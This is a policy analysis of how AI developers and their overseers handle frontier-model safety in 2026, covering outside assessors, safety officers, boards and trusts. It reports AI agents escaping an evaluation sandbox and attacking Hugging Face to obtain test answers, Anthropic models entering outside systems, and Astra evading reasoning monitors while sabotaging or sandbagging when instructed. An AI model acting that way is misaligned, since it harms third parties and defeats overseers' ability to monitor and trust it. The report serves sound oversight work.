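All of this is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to make the steps law as the technology develops. For now, each company can interpret them for itself. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. A company can therefore choose its assessor, negotiate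 what the assessor may see, and report that it has met its commitments.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 and presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. It had also made a more demanding promise on 12 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the pledge with the agreements in his newsletter, thezvi.

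| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR proposed; a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
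| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls this "deep access" and expects it to help assessors find failures the company did not anticipate.

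Apollo will use its access to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model would have little chance of checking the claims about training or internal use.

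Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

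In a hypothetical example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during internal use. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and OpenAI declines. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the finding. If those records are outside the agreed scope, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but not whether it was serious.

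These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public post. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual restrictions, so the evaluation was thorough. But OpenAI could control what the public learned from it. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions makes this kind of control more visible.

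Under a stricter rule in the EU code, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The rule covers only models on the market, whereas OpenAI's assessors also examine models in training and internal use, which fewer outsiders can check.

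Critics say the agreements are much weaker than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz considers the access "nothing like employee level", because the projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and their conversations with staff are limited. He adds that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but received a study of one training run.

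Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside assessors were negotiating over small improvements in access, and that he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. The dismissals reportedly concerned inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety project. Mowshowitz argues that, justified or not, they could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

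Goodfire's independence is a separate question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work will help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is valuable, but it looks more like consulting than an audit.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans further embedded projects. It says it developed the rules with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The security concern is legitimate because an outsider with full access to a frontier model's code could leak or lose code that criminals or foreign governments want. But OpenAI manages the same risk with its own employees, and Altman offered employee-level access without mentioning these limits. On the published terms, OpenAI has plausibly met the accord's requirement for outside assessment but has not yet met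 Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who called METR's assignment extremely narrow, still considers the projects reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

Much less is public about how Anthropic has carried out its own pledge. A fair comparison with OpenAI would need the same details from Anthropic: who the assessors are, how long they stay, which documents and conversations they have access to, and who controls publication.

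Even an assessor with full access could not stop a release under any of the published terms. These agreements mainly make it more likely that somebody has the relevant information and recognises a danger. Their effect on decisions depends on who reads the findings and when. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, which would bring an outsider closer to release decisions by including information on how test results influence them.

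### Roles at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Someone inside the company needs to have the authority to act on an assessor's warning. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared developers' safety frameworks with the responsibilities in the EU code, and it graded the companies again in its 2026 index. The table combines the comparison with the 2026 grades.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
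| Who decides (2025) | One or more of several councils approve the response to a dangerous capability | A leadership team whose members are not specified | No clear process |
| Who monitors the process (2025) | An AGI Safety Council, periodically | Unclear | Owners of individual risks, but no oversight body |
| Audit (2025) | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
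| Grade for safety frameworks (2026) | C | C- | D |
| Grade for governance and accountability (2026) | C- | D+ | F |

Google DeepMind has the most elaborate structure of the three. Its framework named the AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve a response plan. This wording does not determine which council would prevail if they disagreed. The company has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. But the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear in 2026 which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

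At Meta, research and product teams review the remaining risks, together with a group from several disciplines when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, demands more tests or stops it, but the same leaders may also be responsible for the product's success. The 2026 index credits Meta with a more detailed framework and a reasonable whistleblowing policy. It also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Employees who see this may doubt the whistleblowing policy.

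xAI's framework used test scores to decide how widely to release a model, and allowed the company to shut systems down temporarily. It also stated that a model's expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a test had identified, so a bad score did not necessarily stop a release. In 2026 the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about deployment, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, which requires such a connection.

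These grades should be read with some caution. Seven experts awarded them on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Commission could enforce the Act and before the accord. The experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the published grades are averages. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so its grades depend more on what it had published. The index measures policies and conduct that outsiders can see, so a company with a strong but secret review process would score badly.

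The French developer Mistral signed the whole European code but came last in the 2026 index, which recommends that it publish a full safety framework and a governance structure. The code requires developers of systemic-risk models to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A signatory might therefore have a chief risk officer and a board committee that it has disclosed to the AI Office but not to the public.

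## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives an officer and a trust unusual roles in its safety decisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who, together with the chief executive, approves decisions about developing and releasing models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors and receive its reports on risk.

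Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out the officer's duties. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or sabotages the company's safety research. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic uses separate documents where laws such as California's SB 53 differ from it, so it is unclear how many of the policy's promises a state official could enforce.

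### What the officer decides

Besides approving decisions on models, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and oversees how staff carry it out, including whether they have enough resources. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and handles reports of violations.

Many of these duties come together in the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It describes the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Specialists draft the report and other employees criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision and the employees' criticism to the board and the Trust,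 so directors can see objections that management rejected, but normally only after the decision.

| Matter | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve it | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks competitors already pose | Approve it | Must also approve it | Must also approve it |
| Change to the policy | Propose it | Approves it | Gives advice |
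| Choice of external reviewers | No specific role | Gives advice | Must approve them |

The policy gives the officer no express power to halt a model alone. Suppose the officer wants another month of tests and the chief executive wants to release the model now. Since the policy gives the decision to both of them, the officer could argue that the release cannot go ahead without the officer's approval. But the policy has no rule for settling a disagreement. It also does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or whom they report to. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the force of the officer's refusal depends on the board's willingness to defend it.

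There is another gap when a new model comes out between two Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy does not require the company to put that analysis through the same internal criticism and notification steps as a Risk Report. The officer's general duty to approve deployments still applies.

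### A co-founder as officer

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. McCandlish was chief technology officer at the time. Kaplan is also chief science officer, a post in which he guides the company's long-term research and helps oversee the development of its main models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a later change of officer might not appear in it.

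Kaplan therefore has to judge the risks of models whose development he helps lead. This dual role does not fit the EU code's separation of risk monitoring from research, although Anthropic could give the monitoring to another executive.

His shareholding adds to the conflict. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 242,351,170 shares for him, including some stock options. At the November 2026 IPO price of $83, they would be worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave him about $4 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper, including about $400 million of the part he intends to keep.

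Choosing a founder still has advantages. Kaplan understands the models and would be much harder to push aside than a compliance officer hired from outside. He also has one of seven votes in the entity through which the founders control the company. Compared with an independent officer, he probably has more of the power and knowledge needed for effective oversight, but weaker incentives to object.

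### Reports of non-compliance

Employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, who must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy does not expressly extend this rule to complaints about the chief executive.

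Anthropic must investigate each report, document its findings and correct any breach it confirms. It must update the board every quarter on both confirmed and unconfirmed reports, and promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In the policy, Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation and rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an expanded version of these rules, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before deciding whether to report it.

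At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full version. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and to information too sensitive to share so widely. This is reasonable for a company of about 5,300 people, but employees can only report what they know about, and fewer of them can now compare the full report with what they see at work.

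About once a year, an outside firm must also review whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good, so it has the same limit as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

### How the Trust elects directors

The Trust is designed for five trustees. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the Trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has joined it.

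The Trust's main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no right to profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust now elects three of seven directors, and the other stockholders, mainly the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

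Anthropic counts the seventh director as one of the Trust's, which gives the Trust a majority of four to three. But in a serious dispute with the founders, the Trust can be sure of choosing only three directors.

If the trustees believed management was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They could replace their three directors with people who shared their concern, but those directors would still need a fourth vote on the seven-member board, and management could release the model first. All seven directors would also have to use their own judgement, because they must balance the interests of stockholders, the people the company affects and its stated mission. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the Trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not set strategy in the board's place.

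The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no tasks of its own, so its role in any particular release is unclear.

### The Trust's role in Risk Reports

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trustees better ways to learn about risks. They can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must comply. Anthropic also needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, and it must brief them regularly on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses.

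Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review long before then. Reviewers must know how tests can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose success depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Excluding such teams addresses the pressure on auditors that METR's staff member described to the California Senate.

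A review may still come too late. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have usually approved it by then. Anthropic intends to work towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but has not committed to this. A review that the Trust requests may also remain private.

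The Trust has more power in one situation. Anthropic might argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is the closest the trustees come to having a veto, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major part.

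### Doubts about the Trust and the stock-market listing

Before Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, critics had little information about the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that the company had not published the details. The essay argues that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

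Many of Anthropic's public answers addressed the opposite worry. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen most of the board. That limit reassures investors but also confirms part of the critics' case. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis could still happen there.

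Anthropic argues that trustees without a financial stake can weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The power to choose directors is a check if the trustees use it early to elect people who will ask difficult questions for years, but it is a poor way to stop a particular release.

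Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and trading was due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The listing made more of the Trust's rules public and changed who can resist the Trust. Ordinary investors now hold shares with one vote each. Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders cannot use that share to elect the Trust's directors, but it gives them control over the election of the other directors.

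The Trust therefore now faces less of a threat from outside investors and more of one from the founders. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on special matters through a separate class of shares, which they receive mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees worried about safety could refuse to support the founders, but that would mean siding with trustees they may hardly know against the people who run their company.

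Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, whose consent the Trust needs for the seventh director.

The balance would change again if the founders left. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back their special share after a further 450 days, while the Trust keeps its right to appoint directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, but considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its expertise is in doubt as well as its power, because a trustee with a distinguished career in economics or public health may judge a chief executive well without knowing which test of a model is missing.

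### Lapses in the policy's first year

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy:

- It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomous behaviour without first updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.
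- In one area, the tests were not designed to show the margin of safety that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is almost certainly true of the late tests. The missing techniques could matter more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. One of them, best-of-N, lets a model try a task several times and keeps the best result. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would badly underestimate what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

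The company began to track gaps in its techniques and also relaxed some of the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, and stopped requiring a precise margin because it could not yet measure one. These may have been sensible corrections to a first attempt, but they also show the weakness of a policy that a company writes, monitors and revises itself, because the company can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

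The disclosure does not credit the officer, the board or the Trust with finding the lapses, and it does not describe any objection at the time. McCandlish was officer for most of that year. The second version of the policy expanded the officer's duties, which suggests that Anthropic thought the role could be improved, but that version does not link the lapses to the change of officer.

### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

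Early versions of the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the protections for the third level, ASL-3. They include programs that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the blocks, and stronger security against theft of the model. These protections cost money and sometimes inconvenience legitimate users, so the activation is some evidence that the policy affected the company's behaviour. Anthropic itself thinks the policy succeeded in creating pressure to finish difficult safety work.

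In the same month, however, the company narrowed the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible for that danger, but it would be easier to trust if an independent person had approved the change, or if the company had made it well before it needed to comply.

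Anthropic's update log records the new wording but not what the officer, board or Trust did about it. It also does not record who decided to activate the safeguards, or whether anyone wanted to activate them earlier.

### The end of the unconditional pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy Anthropic would pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors.

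Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the new rules, Anthropic must delay a model capable of automating AI research in two cases. The first is when Anthropic cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all relevant competitors can make that case and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. In other situations it may pause but has not promised to. For example, if Anthropic stopped work to fix a dangerous flaw while it was ahead, and a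 competitor announced a similar model three weeks later, the policy would let Anthropic resume with the flaw unfixed because it would no longer have a significant lead.

The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and each will tend to judge its own safeguards favourably. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement, but the people making that judgement have a strong commercial interest in continuing.

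Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, Kaplan helped propose removing the rule that would have given him the strongest grounds for refusing a release. That rule let an officer point to a missing safeguard and insist that the company stop, whereas now the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. The Trust had a right to be consulted but no right to block the change. The policy's changelog records neither a board vote nor the trustees' advice.

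Anthropic has pledged to admit embedded assessors, who could give outsiders a closer view of such judgements. Mowshowitz notes that in its prospectus the company presents other steps to slow AI development as ones the whole industry would have to take together.

### Models that entered outside systems

During 2026, some of Anthropic's models entered the computer systems of outside organisations during evaluations. Developers try to test a model's hacking skills in an isolated environment with invented targets. If the isolation is faulty, a model can end up attacking a real organisation while working on its task. The safety test itself then causes harm, before anybody has asked the officer to approve a release.

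The Responsible Scaling Policy does not suit this problem well. It gives the officer a part in development and deployment decisions but has no specific rule on how to isolate an evaluation or who must approve a risky one. An engineer who sets up a test incorrectly does not know there is a decision to refer to anyone. A faulty test might not count as a breach of the policy, in which case the procedure for reporting non-compliance would not apply.

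One of the policy's goals could help more than another approval step. Anthropic plans to collect records of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. If this covered evaluations, staff might notice within minutes that a model had left its test environment, but this would help only if somebody had the authority to stop the test at once.

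The policy and its update log do not show whether the officer halted any evaluations, when the directors heard of the incidents, or whether the trustees asked for an outside review. More may become public through the Risk Reports, which must discuss noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed from how it had described them. The reports do not have to include the officer's advice or the trustees' questions.

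## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee

Anthropic's safety officer and chief executive approve decisions about models together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees this process and can halt a release without management's consent. Neither Anthropic's officer nor its Trust has such a clear power. In 2026 OpenAI had a serious accident, interrupted training twice and withheld a finished model. It is much easier to find out what management did about these events than what either oversight body did.

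### From a test result to a release

The advisory group follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals with severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards even during development.

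In a hypothetical case, OpenAI tests whether a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. Staff decide in advance that a score of 60% on an automated test would be a warning sign, and the model scores 57%. They send the result to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model is below the threshold, or ask for a slower and more thorough study, perhaps with outside biologists. It can also decide that the model has reached the threshold anyway, because the framework calls for a judgement based on all the evidence, not just the score.

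If the group treats the model as High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works. The group might find that testers got around the protections too easily and recommend releasing the model only to vetted laboratories. The chief executive may accept this advice or release the model to everyone.

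The group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word, because leadership can make the decision without waiting for its opinion. Leadership also chooses the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often can lose the post by not being reappointed. The group must also try to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. This sensibly guards against needless delay, but it makes it harder to press a broad objection such as "we do not understand this model well enough".

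The board committee sees the company's processes, may review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require leaders to tell the committee when they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI has to keep the group's records, so the directors in the example could find the disagreement there, but only if they asked for the records or somebody alerted them. Anthropic's policy is better on this point because its board and Trust receive employees' criticism along with each Risk Report.

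OpenAI's employees can notice such a disagreement by asking for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though limits apply to highly sensitive information. They may also report a suspected violation under the company's policy on raising concerns.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The advisory group reviews the risk that other developers' models already pose, but leadership again makes the final decision.

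The head of preparedness runs the programme from day to day. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for someone to fill the post, lead the technical strategy and carry out the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The post is the company's nearest equivalent to a safety officer, but the framework gives it no power over releases.

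The framework's current text dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that applies parts of it to Californian and European law and keeps the original as its foundation. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by mid-November.

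### The committee and the memorandum with California

The committee took its present form in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Jay Peters reported for The Verge that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until it was safe enough.

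A year later OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object. The attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's promises in connection with the change, and four of its paragraphs concern safety oversight.

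| Paragraph | Provision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | Directors decide what the mission requires |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, oversees model development and deployment, and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety | The details are in a separate contract |
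| 10 | The chair is not a director of the company, but may attend its board's meetings and receives the same information | Other members may sit on both boards |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the risk thresholds would allow it | The paragraph does not expressly mention halting training |

Under paragraph 8, if postponing a model would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, a director may not count the stockholders' loss as a reason to go ahead. But the board might still make the same decision, because the company's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a director could argue that people would benefit from having the model sooner or that the money would pay for safety research.

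The separation in paragraph 10 is also partial. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and the memorandum requires only the committee's chair and, within a year, one other director to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The committee's chair has a right to whatever information executives share with the company's board, so a problem they don't report to that board may not reach him either.

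Paragraph 11 matters most when a danger falls outside the framework. If a chatbot were below every threshold for weapons and hacking but encouraged some distressed users to harm themselves, the framework would not prevent its release, but the committee could. According to the news agency UNB, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire spectrum of safety" and not only threats to human existence. That is a lot for a few directors with other careers to cover.

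The memorandum gives the committee more power than the framework does, because it lets the committee itself require changes, whereas the framework leaves it to the full board to reverse decisions. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but doesn't need approval, so it could still weaken the committee after giving notice. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

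It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. Under Paragraph 9, the committee's approval right covers the company's actions in both development and deployment. Paragraph 11 allows the committee to require "mitigation measures", but the strongest one it lists is halting a release. The committee could probably block a dangerous training run by refusing approval, though a company that wanted to resist could argue that the committee lacks this power.

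### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's lawsuit as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

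GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that another, which OpenAI had not released or named, played a key role and that the company has since deactivated it.

Part of the danger came from the way safety tests work. The framework calls for testing a version of a model that hardly ever refuses a request on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do. This removes one layer of protection, so the company has to rely on isolation and monitoring. In July the isolation failed, and nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

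OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The incident therefore did not begin with a manager overruling a reviewer's objection. The framework's main procedure did not apply because there was no release to approve. It is unclear whether the advisory group or the committee had examined the test environment beforehand.

### Pauses in training and the release of Astra

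Several decisions about safety followed in quick succession. The published explanations credit them to the company as a whole.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | The company and its chief scientist |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | The company |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | The company |
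| After 20 September | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days | The company |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The company and its head of safety systems |

If OpenAI followed its own rules, the advisory group made a recommendation before Astra's release and the committee had a chance to object. The committee might also have demanded the August pause. But OpenAI's two statements justifying the release, *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), mention neither body. They don't show whether anybody asked for more tests or voted against the release.

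Before Astra was finished, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions until it had set new requirements, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

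OpenAI could argue that the strict rule did not apply in August because it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and announced that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August, so it may have had to define the standard and judge whether Astra met it within the same few weeks, and the framework lets leadership make both decisions.

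The company did present substantial evidence. In one test, staff gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

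OpenAI also introduced much stricter monitoring. Constantin reports that it examines all the text a model generates and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%. The Hugging Face attack in July lasted around 60 hours, so a monitor that met the 30-minute target would have warned OpenAI before 1% of that time had passed.

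OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes out while working. Monitors read this reasoning to check for problems. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes do so while sabotaging a task or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. OpenAI had seen Astra do this mainly when instructed to, and found that it broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

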